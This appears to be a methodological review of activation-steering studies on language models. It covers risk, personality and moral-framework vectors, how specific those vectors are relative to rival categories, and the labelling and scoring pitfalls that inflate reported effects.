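Zhu and colleagues built their more effective risk vectors from gambles. Each gamble had some probability of winning $100, $50 or nothing. For one vector, they had the Gemma model choose between two gambles, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble, and repeated this 3,000 times. The model saw only the current pair.

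This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores a set of options by moving between them at random, with rules that make it spend more time on some than on others. Suppose the model has some level of liking π for each gamble, and picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

The chain then spends time on each gamble in proportion to π, the strength of the model's preference for it. If π is twice as high for one gamble as for another, the chain switches to the first with probability 2/3 and back with probability 1/3, so in the long run it spends twice as long on the first. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the record of choices to get a score for every possible gamble.

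They then showed the model each gamble alone, asked for one word on how appealing it was, and recorded the activations. They fitted a regression to predict the scores from these activations, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The weights, scaled to a length of 1, formed the steering vector. They made a second vector in the same way but replaced the scores with the model's stated price for playing each gamble.

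Both methods measure the model's preference for a gamble, which is different from its preference for risk. A cautious person and a reckless one would both prefer a guaranteed $100 to a guaranteed $50. If the model ranked gambles by their average payoff and ignored risk, the regression would still find a vector, but it would point towards higher average payoffs. To isolate an attitude to risk, the researchers would need to compare gambles with the same average payoff, such as a guaranteed $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100.

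A vector for attractive offers would not obviously make the model prefer a gamble to a sure amount, so the vectors probably contained something more, though it may not have been a taste for risk. In the sample prompt for the steering test, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order when collecting the 3,000 choices, but don't report doing so for the steering test. If the gamble was always option A, a vector that only made the model more likely to answer A would have looked like a taste for risk.

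### Choosing late and rating early

Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to rate, from 1 to 7, the riskiness of 150 activities, including bungee jumping and passing off someone else's work as your own. The layers most effective for changing these ratings differed from those most effective for changing choices.

| Source of the vector | Best layer for choices | Best layer for ratings |
|---|---|---|
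| Words about risk and safety | 41 | 2 |
| Prices for gambles | 39 | 28 |
| Choices between gambles | 39 | 8 |

They compare this to the human mind, in which perception comes before decision. The pattern also fits Weber and colleagues' distinction between perceived risk, which a rating expresses, and choice, which also depends on attitude toward risk and expected benefit. If the model has separate variables for perceiving risk and for choosing, "risk aversion" is too broad a name for either variable.

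A simpler explanation is that the two tasks require different kinds of answer. Layers 39 and 41 are among the last of Gemma's 42 layers, so a vector added there can act almost directly on the scores for "A" and "B". A vector added at layer 2 or 8 can still change how the model interprets "bungee jumping". The difference could therefore come from the answer format, letters or numbers, rather than from how the model perceives and decides.

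The layers are also hard to compare because Zhu and colleagues fitted a new vector at each one. The vectors from choices and from prices were supposed to measure the same preference, but at layer 1 they pointed in largely opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.63. The correlation was 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. The researchers report the best layer for each task, so it is unclear how well any single vector at a single layer would change both choices and ratings.

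The vector from the word lists barely changed choices, but it had a larger effect on risk ratings than the price vector in three of four comparisons, which covered two sizes of Gemma, each steered in both directions. That makes sense if a contrast between "danger" and "safety" affects how dangerous things seem. In the smaller model, no vector changed choices much, because the model always took the gamble even without steering.

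In a final test, the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". When steered towards risk with the vector from choices, it more often played down the activity, for example by calling stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense". But the researchers added the vector at the final layer, where it can do little except make the same words more or less likely at every step. In one of their examples, the effect was reversed, and the model called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" when steered towards caution with the price vector but mentioned the dangers when steered towards risk.

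### Twenty patterns in 3,200 scenarios

A model's choice in a single gamble is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary conversations, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, tested models in a much wider range of situations. They doubt that human trait structures carry over to models, and used questionnaires only to decide which situations to cover. Their 20 behavioural patterns include DOSPERT's five risk domains, as well as organisation, obedience, fairness and sensation-seeking.

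Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 160 scenarios for each pattern, or 3,200 in total. In a quarter of them, the model says what it would do itself. In the others, it gives everyday advice, recommends how to handle a task or carries out the task. Each scenario has two options, both meant to be sensible. In one about recreational risk, the model chooses between swinging on a rope from a low branch over deep water and from a high platform over shallower water.

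Liu and colleagues compared these choices with the same models' answers to the original questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two differed by an average of 22.7 points. Consistent answers can produce a gap like this. For example, someone who says they are fairly unlikely to bet a day's income might score 33 on a questionnaire, then turn down every bet in the scenarios and score 0. It would be more informative to know whether the models with the boldest self-reports also made the boldest choices.

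The choices were at least repeatable. Within one type of scenario, a model's profiles across the 20 patterns on two random halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93. Between types, the average correlation was 0.76. A model's own choices agreed less well with how it handled tasks, which limits how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour from what it says it would do.

The researchers built a steering vector, which they call an axis, for each pattern from a separate set of 40 scenarios. For each scenario, Claude wrote an action at each end of the pattern and a rationale for each action. The axis is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of rationale. The researchers added it at one layer while the model read and answered new scenarios.

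Without steering, seven models chose the "risky" option in 21.3% of cases. Steering towards that option raised the figure to 82.7%, and steering away from it lowered the figure to 9.6%. Axes built only from first-person scenarios also worked on advice and tasks, though somewhat less strongly.

This control is much stronger than in the Bloom experiments, but the figures are averages over all 20 patterns, and Liu and colleagues don't report results for the five risk domains separately. They also use "risky" very broadly. In a scenario about organisation, for example, the risky option is leaving a spice cupboard in a mess. The risky option was always labelled A. A preference for that letter probably explains little of the result, because the axes came from text without lettered options and random vectors of the same length had little effect in Llama, but swapping the letters would have been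 an easy way to check.

### The intended choice for the wrong reason

A model can choose the intended option without showing the intended disposition, which Liu and colleagues call *trait drift*. In one scenario, two axes for low organisation both made Llama leave six bags of groceries unpacked. With the axis built from rationales, its stated reason was that this felt "more spontaneous and flexible", while with an axis built from the actions, it was that it was not in the mood to unpack. A test that counted only choices would miss this difference.

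Across the 20 patterns, the axis from rationales and the axis from actions had an average cosine of 0.37. That is far above what is expected for random vectors, but the part they share makes up only about 0.37² = 14% of each one's squared length. Some of the difference comes from the design, because Liu and colleagues told Claude to put only the motive in the rationale and only the behaviour in the action, so the action axis inevitably picked up words for sorting, buying or climbing.

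Liu and colleagues consider the axis from rationales more faithful to the intended trait, but their risk example is less clear than their grocery example. With that axis, the model chose the high rope swing and wrote that it had considered the height and was confident it could swing safely. With the axis from actions, it also chose the high swing, but described the plunge in breathless detail and wrote "I'm alive". Liu and colleagues treat this as a drift from accepting risk to romanticising danger. Yet their definition of recreational risk-taking includes accepting danger for the sake of thrill or "aliveness". The answer from the rationale axis may therefore match the trait less well, because being confident of safety means perceiving less risk rather than tolerating more.

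The stated reasons also need careful reading because each option in the scenarios came with a reason for choosing it. The high-platform option, for instance, included the phrase "the intensity and novelty of the bigger arc". A steered model could choose that option for some other reason and then paraphrase the one supplied. Liu and colleagues give a handful of examples of trait drift but do not report how often it happened with each kind of axis.

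### Whether one risk axis moves the others

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 axes mostly pointed in different directions, with a median absolute cosine of 0.13. The risk domains were the main exception, with cosines from 0.44 to 0.87. Liu and colleagues say they expected this because they regard the domains as one kind of risk-taking in five settings. The overlap resembles Frey and colleagues' general factor more than five separate dispositions.

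The overlap is more striking because the scenarios were written to keep the domains apart. The instructions for financial risk, for example, excluded general thrill-seeking and ethical looseness. But the instructions for different domains shared wording, often describing someone "more willing" to accept some danger in return for a benefit. Claude may have repeated that wording in the rationales, which would make the axes more alike.

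The researchers tested whether each of the 20 axes affected patterns other than its own. For each axis, they used three other patterns: the one whose axis was most similar, one whose axis had a typical cosine with it, and the one whose axis was closest to perpendicular. They measured the difference, in percentage points, between the share of risky choices when steering towards the risky option and the share when steering away from it.

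| Axis used for steering | Average cosine with the pattern's own axis (absolute size) | Average change in risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern's own | 1 | 77.9 |
| Most similar | 0.48 | 63.0 |
| Typical | 0.14 | 28.0 |
| Closest to perpendicular | 0.01 | 42.8 |
| Random vector | about 0 | 9.1 |

On average, the axis most similar to a pattern's own had about four-fifths as much effect. For a risk domain, that axis would normally belong to another risk domain, so an axis for financial risk probably also changes choices about health or recreation. However, Liu and colleagues do not report results for pairs of risk domains separately, and the 63.0 figure includes patterns unrelated to DOSPERT.

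Even a large effect on other risk domains would not show that the model has a general disposition towards risk, because nearly perpendicular axes also changed choices by 42.8 points. In one case, the axis for recreational risk made the model leave a workbench untidy so that it could carry on the next weekend. The axes may all make the model prefer the less controlled option, whether or not there is any danger.

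This overlap could cause problems for a developer who wants an assistant to disagree with its users more often. DOSPERT classes open disagreement as a social risk and passing off someone else's work as your own as an ethical one. The two kinds of risk-taking correlated at only 0.04 among the students in Weber and colleagues' later sample. If their axes overlap in the model as much as the reported range suggests, a vector meant to make the assistant more candid could also make it more willing to cheat.

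## Testing a steering vector against a competing category

Liu and colleagues' axes changed risky choices far more than random vectors did, but steering with the axis for the most similar other pattern was about four-fifths as effective as steering with the pattern's own axis. Steering studies usually compare a vector with a random one or with no steering, and neither comparison can show whether the vector works through the category it is named after.

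### What the usual baselines leave out

A vector built by contrasting a Kantian instruction with a neutral one has a component for using some ethical framework and a component for using Kant's in particular. An unsteered model gets neither component, and a random vector contains almost none of either because it is nearly perpendicular to both. The Kantian vector could therefore beat both baselines even if its Kant-specific component were zero.

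Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared baselines for a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. None of 320 random vectors matched the effect of the real one. They then made 320 vectors from the original pairs of examples, but swapped the two members of randomly chosen pairs before subtracting. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector missed the researchers' strict significance threshold. But those four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Shuffling the pairs therefore gives a stricter baseline, but the shuffled vectors can still contain the target category.

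A comparison with a vector built for a different purpose is easier to interpret. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. They scored each vector's effect as a fraction of the effect of copying activations from a prompt with correct examples into the chosen layer and every later one. The past-tense vector scored 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but a vector of the same length for another task scored at least 0.61. They also steered a Llama model to translate English into Spanish, where the translation vector scored 0.82 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. Both vectors easily beat the random baseline, so it took the extra comparisons to show that only the translation vector was specific to its task.

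### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun replace the random vector with one built in the same way for a rival category. Their rivals are Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, one because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the other because the lie would do more harm than good. The test therefore has to score an answer's reasons rather than its decision. It has five steps:

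1. Build a vector for each framework with the same recipe, layer and situations. Xu and Sun contrasted an instruction that defined the framework with one that asked only for a decision and the reasons for it.
2. Steer with each vector and score every answer for *both* frameworks. A judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for using the framework's standard, for applying it to the situation and for basing the conclusion on it. Dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1.
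3. Compute how much more each vector raises its own framework's score than the rival vector does.
4. Check that ordinary prompts separate the frameworks. If they don't, the judge may be unable to tell the frameworks apart, and a vector's failure would mean little.
5. Test whether the difference between the vectors is too small to be useful.

For the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U, the *specificity* in step 3 is

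Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

average Spec = ½ [Spec(K) + Spec(U)]

Here are some invented scores:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Each vector raises its own score by 0.20, which would count as success in most steering studies. But Spec(K) is 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01 and Spec(U) is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02, so the average is only 0.015.

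Xu and Sun define a vector's *selectivity* as the change in its own framework's score minus the change in the rival's. In the example, selectivity is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02 for the Kantian vector and 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 for the utilitarian one. The average is again 0.015. Researchers can also calculate selectivity for prompts, which lets them compare prompting and steering on one scale.

Averaging Spec(K) and Spec(U) guards against error when one vector is stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.3 and the utilitarian vector raised both by 0.2, Spec(K) would be 0.1 even though neither vector favoured its own framework. Spec(U) would be −0.1, so the average would correctly be zero. The errors cancel exactly only if both scores respond equally to whatever the vectors have in common.

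The last step needs an equivalence test. A small study can easily miss a large effect, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and check whether the data rule it out. Xu and Sun chose 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. They class a pair of vectors as below the margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is under 1/12 and a second statistical test agrees. An estimate of 0.03 with an upper limit of 0.05 would meet the first condition, but the same estimate with an upper limit of 0.11 would leave the question undetermined.

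In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a test of discriminant validity for an intervention rather than a questionnaire.

### Splitting two vectors into shared and specific components

Any two vectors v₁ and v₂ have a shared component, s, and a specific component, d:

s = (v₁ + v₂) / 2 and d = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

so that v₁ = s + d and v₂ = s − d. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, then v₁·v₂ = c, and

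|d|² = (|v₁|² − 2 v₁·v₂ + |v₂|²) / 4 = (2 − 2c) / 4 = (1 − c) / 2

The specific component therefore has length √((1 − c)/2). By the same steps, |s|² = (1 + c)/2. The two components are perpendicular because s·d = (|v₁|² − |v₂|²)/4 = 0. Their squared lengths add up to 1.

For c = 0.875, |d|² is 0.125/2 = 0.0625, so the specific component has a quarter of the vector's length. The shared component has a length of about 0.97. To add one unit of the specific component, a developer would have to add four units of the Kantian vector, which would also add almost 3.9 units of the shared component.

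In the three models that Xu and Sun studied, the average cosine between Kantian and utilitarian vectors was between 0.85 and 0.90, which leaves 5–8% of the squared length for the specific component. For vectors for an optimistic or a pessimistic tone, it was between 0.2 and 0.5, which leaves 25–40%. These shares alone do not predict the effect of steering, since a model might respond much more strongly to a small specific component than to a large shared one.

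The component shared by the two framework vectors seems to mainly represent a request to apply some framework. It was closer to the vector for an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework than to the vector for a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions. Vectors for Aristotelian virtue ethics and two kinds of social contract theory also contained it. It may not be specific to ethics, because its cosine similarity with the component shared by requests for an economic and a legal perspective was about 0.7.

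### Frameworks fail where tones pass

Xu and Sun tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used eight moral situations for the main experiment and 24 more for one recipe at the higher dose. The table gives average specificity for the vectors and the corresponding measure for prompts, on which 1 would be perfect separation. "Natural length" is the length of the average shift the instruction itself causes in the activations.

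| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts defining a framework | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Framework vectors, below natural length | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompts naming a tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

In the main experiment, every combination of recipe and dose was below the margin in all three models. Some pairs of vectors produced identical answers, which gives a specificity of zero regardless of the judge. This happened in 5% of pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen at the higher dose.

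In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or fabricate evidence. When Xu and Sun asked OLMo for a Kantian answer, the answer was that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal law, and it scored 1 for Kantian and 0 for utilitarian reasoning. With either steering vector, the model gave almost the same answer as without steering, about fairness and due process, and its Kantian and utilitarian scores both stayed at 0.83. Those scores are generous for an answer that mentions neither theory, and they left little room for either vector to raise them.

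The results from the main experiment are weaker than they look. The largest doses were only between a sixth and a half of the natural length, and no vector raised its own framework's score by a useful amount on the eight situations. Two vectors can be interchangeable because neither has much effect. In Qwen, most of the identical answers were the same as the unsteered answer.

The larger doses are more informative, but their results are less decisive. At twice the natural length, the test was inconclusive for Llama and Qwen. OLMo exceeded the margin, but its text lost coherence or accuracy. Both OLMo vectors also lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, so the model was not moving towards two different frameworks. The data rule out useful specificity at low doses, but they do not rule out a small amount at high doses.

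The tone vectors are the best evidence that the problem is the frameworks rather than the method. At twice their natural length, they exceeded the margin in all three models, according to both judges, and each moved the answers towards its own tone. Their effect was 25–40% as large as that of tone prompts.

### Steering with the specific component alone

One remedy is to discard s and steer along d, the *specific axis*. At its natural length, d gave about a tenth of the selectivity of a prompt. A random vector as long as the framework vectors was equally selective, because disturbing the models tended to lower utilitarian scores more than Kantian ones. At higher doses, the specific axis recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the prompt's effect while the text stayed acceptably coherent and accurate, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector. Even higher doses damaged the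 text.

Xu and Sun also tried to reproduce the prompt's effect inside the model. At every layer, they replaced the activation of the last prompt token with its activation under a framework instruction. The model then predicted the same next token as it would with the instruction, but the rest of the answer hardly changed, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often gave identical answers. With a real prompt, every new token can attend to the instruction, but here the instruction was not in the text.

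Shih and colleagues also found that copying a natural activation into one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it into all later layers. Their successful steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in activation in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A steering vector can evidently produce the same behaviour as a prompt without recreating the activation that the prompt causes.

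The narrow range of models and layers tested limits how far we can generalise from Xu and Sun's results. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments steered at a single layer. When the researchers tried other layers, one of 24 combinations reached the margin. The scoring is also a limitation. The main judge, a Qwen model, agreed less with the other judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on Kantian scores (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34) than on utilitarian scores (0.43 to 0.68). The judges still agreed on how to classify every pair of vectors they both scored in the main experiment, and both could tell the prompted answers apart. But they might miss a subtle Kantian shift, and no humans checked the scores.

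### Studies that report separate moral directions

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports two separate directions in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One tracks whether a question mentions a rule or asks about consequences, and the other tracks whether the correct verdict is permissive or prohibitive. Each direction correlated at 0.85 or more with its own property and below 0.06 with the other. The questions balanced the two properties, which limits how strongly a direction that closely follows one can correlate with the other.

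This finding is compatible with Xu and Sun's, because Shi separated the type of question from the verdict and did not separate Kantian from utilitarian reasoning. In Shi's design, rules and consequences are the two ends of a single direction. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever they share, so the direction resembles Xu and Sun's specific axis more than either of their framework vectors.

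Steering along the vector shifted verdicts about 2.3 times as much as steering along random vectors did. Shi scored only whether the model called an act acceptable, so the experiment cannot show whether steering changed the model's reasons. At the main steering strength, the model became more inclined to say "acceptable" for every type of question. Shi argues against a general bias towards acceptance because, in a set of conflicting questions, steering corrected three of ten answers to rule questions and changed none of the ten answers to consequence questions. But a general bias would give the same result if the model already accepted most of the acts in the consequence questions.

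The direction may also depend on wording. On newly written questions, the probe identified the type of question 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their framework probes.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to control whether a model's answers were utilitarian or deontological. They looked for layers where attention heads that carry information about both frameworks feed into units associated with only one. Suppressing that flow to the units for the unwanted framework changed the answers. In Llama, steering toward utilitarianism raised the utilitarian share from 62% to 84%, and steering toward deontology lowered it to 20%. In Vicuna, however, steering toward utilitarianism lowered the utilitarian share from 81% to 61%.

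For finer control, they extracted a utilitarian direction g_U and a deontological direction g_D, then made the smallest edit that would give an activation h' satisfying

k (g_D − g_U)·h' = log(α_D / α_U)

where α_D and α_U are the requested weights and k is a constant. Equal weights make the right-hand side zero, so the edited activation then leans equally towards both frameworks. Only the difference between the directions matters, so anything they share cancels out. In Llama the utilitarian share ended up within five percentage points of the request at every setting.

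That share is a measure of which framework the model *names*. Each answer opens with the words "From a", and Yuan and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

utilitarian share = p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)]

The two shares always add up to 1, so this measure cannot detect the outcome Xu and Sun were testing for, in which both kinds of reasoning become stronger or weaker together. If an edit doubled both probabilities, for example, the shares would stay the same. The opening words also call for a framework, leaving only a choice between two, which may be much easier to steer than an ordinary answer.

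Human readers thought the justification matched the framework each answer named in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. But they judged only the named framework, so an answer that applied both frameworks could still count as a match. Scoring these answers for both would show whether Yuan and colleagues' more elaborate edits succeed where a single added vector fails.

There is separate evidence that a direction can make a model more likely to name a moral standard without making it judge by that standard. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 14 models, adding a direction for the moral category raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in sentences that called for naming the standard at issue. In sentences that called for a judgement, the direction made evaluations of both moral and non-moral material more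 negative.

### Rival categories and independent attributes

Researchers had already developed tests for whether an edit changes one property and leaves others alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, used facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other things. They might take the part of the activation for "Paris" that supposedly represents its continent and replace it with the matching part for "Tokyo". If they have found the right part, Llama2-7B should now say that Paris is in Asia but that people there still speak French. Their score has two components:

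Cause = share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value

Iso = share of cases in which another attribute keeps its old value

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 50%. The best method, which Huang and colleagues had trained to meet both goals, scored 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompts. Sparse autoencoders scored 49% and 47%, about the same as leaving the model unchanged. No method could change a city's country without also affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude, but language and continent could be separated. *SAEBench* (2025) and *MIB* (2025) later included versions of the test in their benchmarks for interpretability methods.

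*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tests whether a steering vector preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to its target, and whether it still does so when the type of input changes. Vectors meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, or from making claims its source did not support, mostly passed the first two tests but consistently failed the third. Each test applies to one vector at a time, so the results do not show whether a vector for a neighbouring category would have had the same effect.

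RAVEL requires other attributes to stay fixed, which suits properties that can vary independently. This requirement would be wrong for rival frameworks, because an answer that relies more on Kant should usually rely less on utility. In the cheating example, the Kantian prompt lowered the utilitarian score from 0.83 to 0. That drop would be a failure under Iso but is a success under the competing-target test, which measures only whether the two vectors have different effects on the same score.

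Personality traits fall between these cases. A person can be both conscientious and agreeable, so a good conscientiousness vector need not make a model less agreeable, and RAVEL's standard, that the vector should leave agreeableness unchanged, seems the natural one. But both traits may partly reflect a generally attractive personality, and a conscientiousness vector that raised agreeableness slightly would fail that standard even if it raised conscientiousness much more. Comparing it with an agreeableness vector made the same way would show whether it did anything that the agreeableness vector could not.

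## How weak constructs distort steering evaluations

Comparing a conscientiousness vector with an agreeableness vector is useful only if someone can recognise each trait in a model's answers. When a trait is vaguely defined, errors can enter well before that comparison, and several of them make a vector look better than it is. Suppose an accounting firm wants its AI assistant to be more prudent, but nobody has decided whether prudence means foreseeing problems, avoiding risks or sounding measured. The developers collect texts labelled prudent and imprudent, then subtract the model's average activations on the imprudent texts from its average activations on the prudent ones. They steer the assistant with the resulting vector, ask another model to score the answers for prudence, and report that they have found a "prudence vector".

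### Labels that follow something else

Some of the labels will be wrong, and the damage depends on the kind of mistake. If labellers put 20% of the texts in each group by accident, the difference of means is

(0.8P + 0.2I) − (0.2P + 0.8I) = 0.6(P − I)

where P and I are the true averages for prudent and imprudent texts. The vector is 40% too short but points the right way, so a larger dose makes up for the errors. If labellers instead tend to call long answers prudent, the vector gains a component for length, and neither a larger dose nor more examples will remove it.

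Without a definition of prudence, the second mistake is hard to notice, because labellers who all rely on length will agree. Labels can also correlate with the source of a text, as the levels of the Bloom questions partly did.

### Contrasts that vary several things

Even correct labels can give a misleading vector if the two groups of examples differ in more than the category. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When they built their vectors, answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector pointing from taboo to expected could therefore favour either expected behaviour or the letter C. To find out which, they kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for each category.

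With the original letter assignment, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the opposite answer by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, the original letters still gained between 3.00 and 4.13, while the scores for the intended meanings changed by between −0.97 and 2.18. A part of the vector with 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

On a dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meanings more closely than the letters under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on this dataset but at later layers in the main experiment, where the letter effect emerged mostly at later layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain the difference better than the dataset does.

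Steering results also depend on where researchers record the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested steering towards behaviours that included emoji-heavy answers, an angry style and refusals. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that already displayed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that an activation recorded just before a model acts is more useful for steering than one recorded afterwards. If so, finished examples of prudent writing may be a poor source for a prudence vector, even if people have labelled them well.

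### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The quickest way to score a steered model is to use a probe trained on the same labels as the vector. If w is the probe's list of weights, its reading at the steered layer becomes

w·(h + a·v) = w·h + a(w·v)

so whenever w·v is positive, the score rises with the dose, whatever the model goes on to write. The Bloom probe that scored its own steering had this problem.

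A separate judge avoids the circularity but may give high scores for a general tone. If the rubric for prudence mentions only prudence, a calm, well-organised answer can score highly even when it recommends skipping an audit. Luo and colleagues checked their automatic judge against three human raters, and it did badly, with an average accuracy score of 0.562 across categories, where 1 is perfect. They therefore based their conclusions about free text on the human ratings, which supported the claim that steering helped a DeepSeek model correct factual errors, but not the same claim for a Qwen model.

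Agreement between two automatic judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because both judges may give higher scores to the same tone. Evaluators learn more by having a judge score every answer for several traits, including some that nobody was trying to change.

### Forced choices and free text

Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for a judge, but steering can change a model's choices without changing how it writes. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing each vector's layer and dose on one set of multiple-choice questions and testing it on another. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second.

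Raj then had the models answer open-ended questions, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering slightly increased hallucination whether the researcher added the vector or subtracted it, perhaps because either change disturbed the model. The evaluation used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and no one checked this judge against human ratings.

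Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch with published vectors for two Llama 2 models, using judges whose scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but not refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but clearly increased sycophancy in free text. Panickssery and colleagues had also seen the sycophancy vector slightly lower the multiple-choice score, which may have led readers to underrate it. A test that counts only choices can also miss trait drift, because it doesn't record the reasons for them.

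### Nine effects instead of three

Suppose the accounting firm builds vectors for diligence, prudence and candour. Its report announces that they raise their own traits by 20, 12 and 12 points out of 100. It would not be unusual to stop there, since Goyal and Daumé found that most steering studies looked for side effects only on general abilities, such as fluency and benchmark performance. The full table of invented results is:

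| | Diligence | Prudence | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence vector | **20** | 15 | 10 |
| Prudence vector | 16 | **12** | 8 |
| Candour vector | 24 | 18 | **12** |

The numbers in bold are the ones in the report. But the candour vector raises diligence more than the diligence vector does, and it raises prudence half as much again as the prudence vector. A single common effect accounts for the whole table:

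effect = row average × column average / overall average

For the prudence vector's effect on diligence, this gives 12 × 20 / 15 = 16. The same calculation gives the other eight entries exactly. The vectors differ only in strength, and the traits differ only in how strongly they respond, so the trait names explain none of the differences between entries. All three vectors could simply be making the answers longer and more formal. The competing-target test would reveal that the effect is shared, because it compares entries in the same column. If every number outside the diagonal were 2 or 3, the same three successes would be much better evidence for three separate traits.

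In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a real table of this kind for each of three models. They steered with about 50 vectors at several strengths and had a judge score the answers to 96 prompts for 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness and concision. Between 33% and 50% of the side effects they tested were statistically significant. One pattern, ranging from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in each table.

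How the judge scores answers does not seem to explain this pattern. When the same judge scored unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variation. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. Elaboration did not explain all the effects either, because about half of the significant ones stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

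The side effects also depended on which of two behaviours the researchers steered. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like these. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict such differences. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained only 23%. In Raj's experiments, too, the correlation between cosines and side effects was only 0.29.

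A table can hide differences between vectors if its columns are too broad. In Yap's table of five agent traits, a single pattern accounts for about 84% of the squared effects, even without the deference column, which is the autonomy column with its sign reversed. But at their most effective doses, the vectors made the agent act differently. With the tool-use vector, 88% of its actions were web searches, while with the autonomy vector, its actions were split between searching and running code.

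### Unreliable vectors and invalid ones

A vector is unreliable if its effect varies widely from prompt to prompt, and invalid if it changes something other than what its name refers to. A prudence vector that made every answer more formal would be reliable but invalid. A developer can sometimes fix unreliability with better data or a different steering strength, but the same changes may only make an invalid vector affect the wrong behaviour more consistently.

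Early studies mostly reported average effects, which can hide unreliability. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested individual questions from 40 datasets on a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer at seven steering strengths and fitted a line to the results. In several datasets, the line sloped downward for nearly half of the questions, meaning that the preference tended to fall as steering increased.

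The format of the answers explained part of this variation. Although the examples were balanced between A and B and between Yes and No, many vectors worked better when the target answer was a particular option, such as Yes. This is a sign of invalidity as well as unreliability, because the strength of a trait should not depend on which word expresses it. Steering tended to work well or badly on the same datasets in both models, so the problem seemed to come more from the behaviour or its examples than from a particular model.

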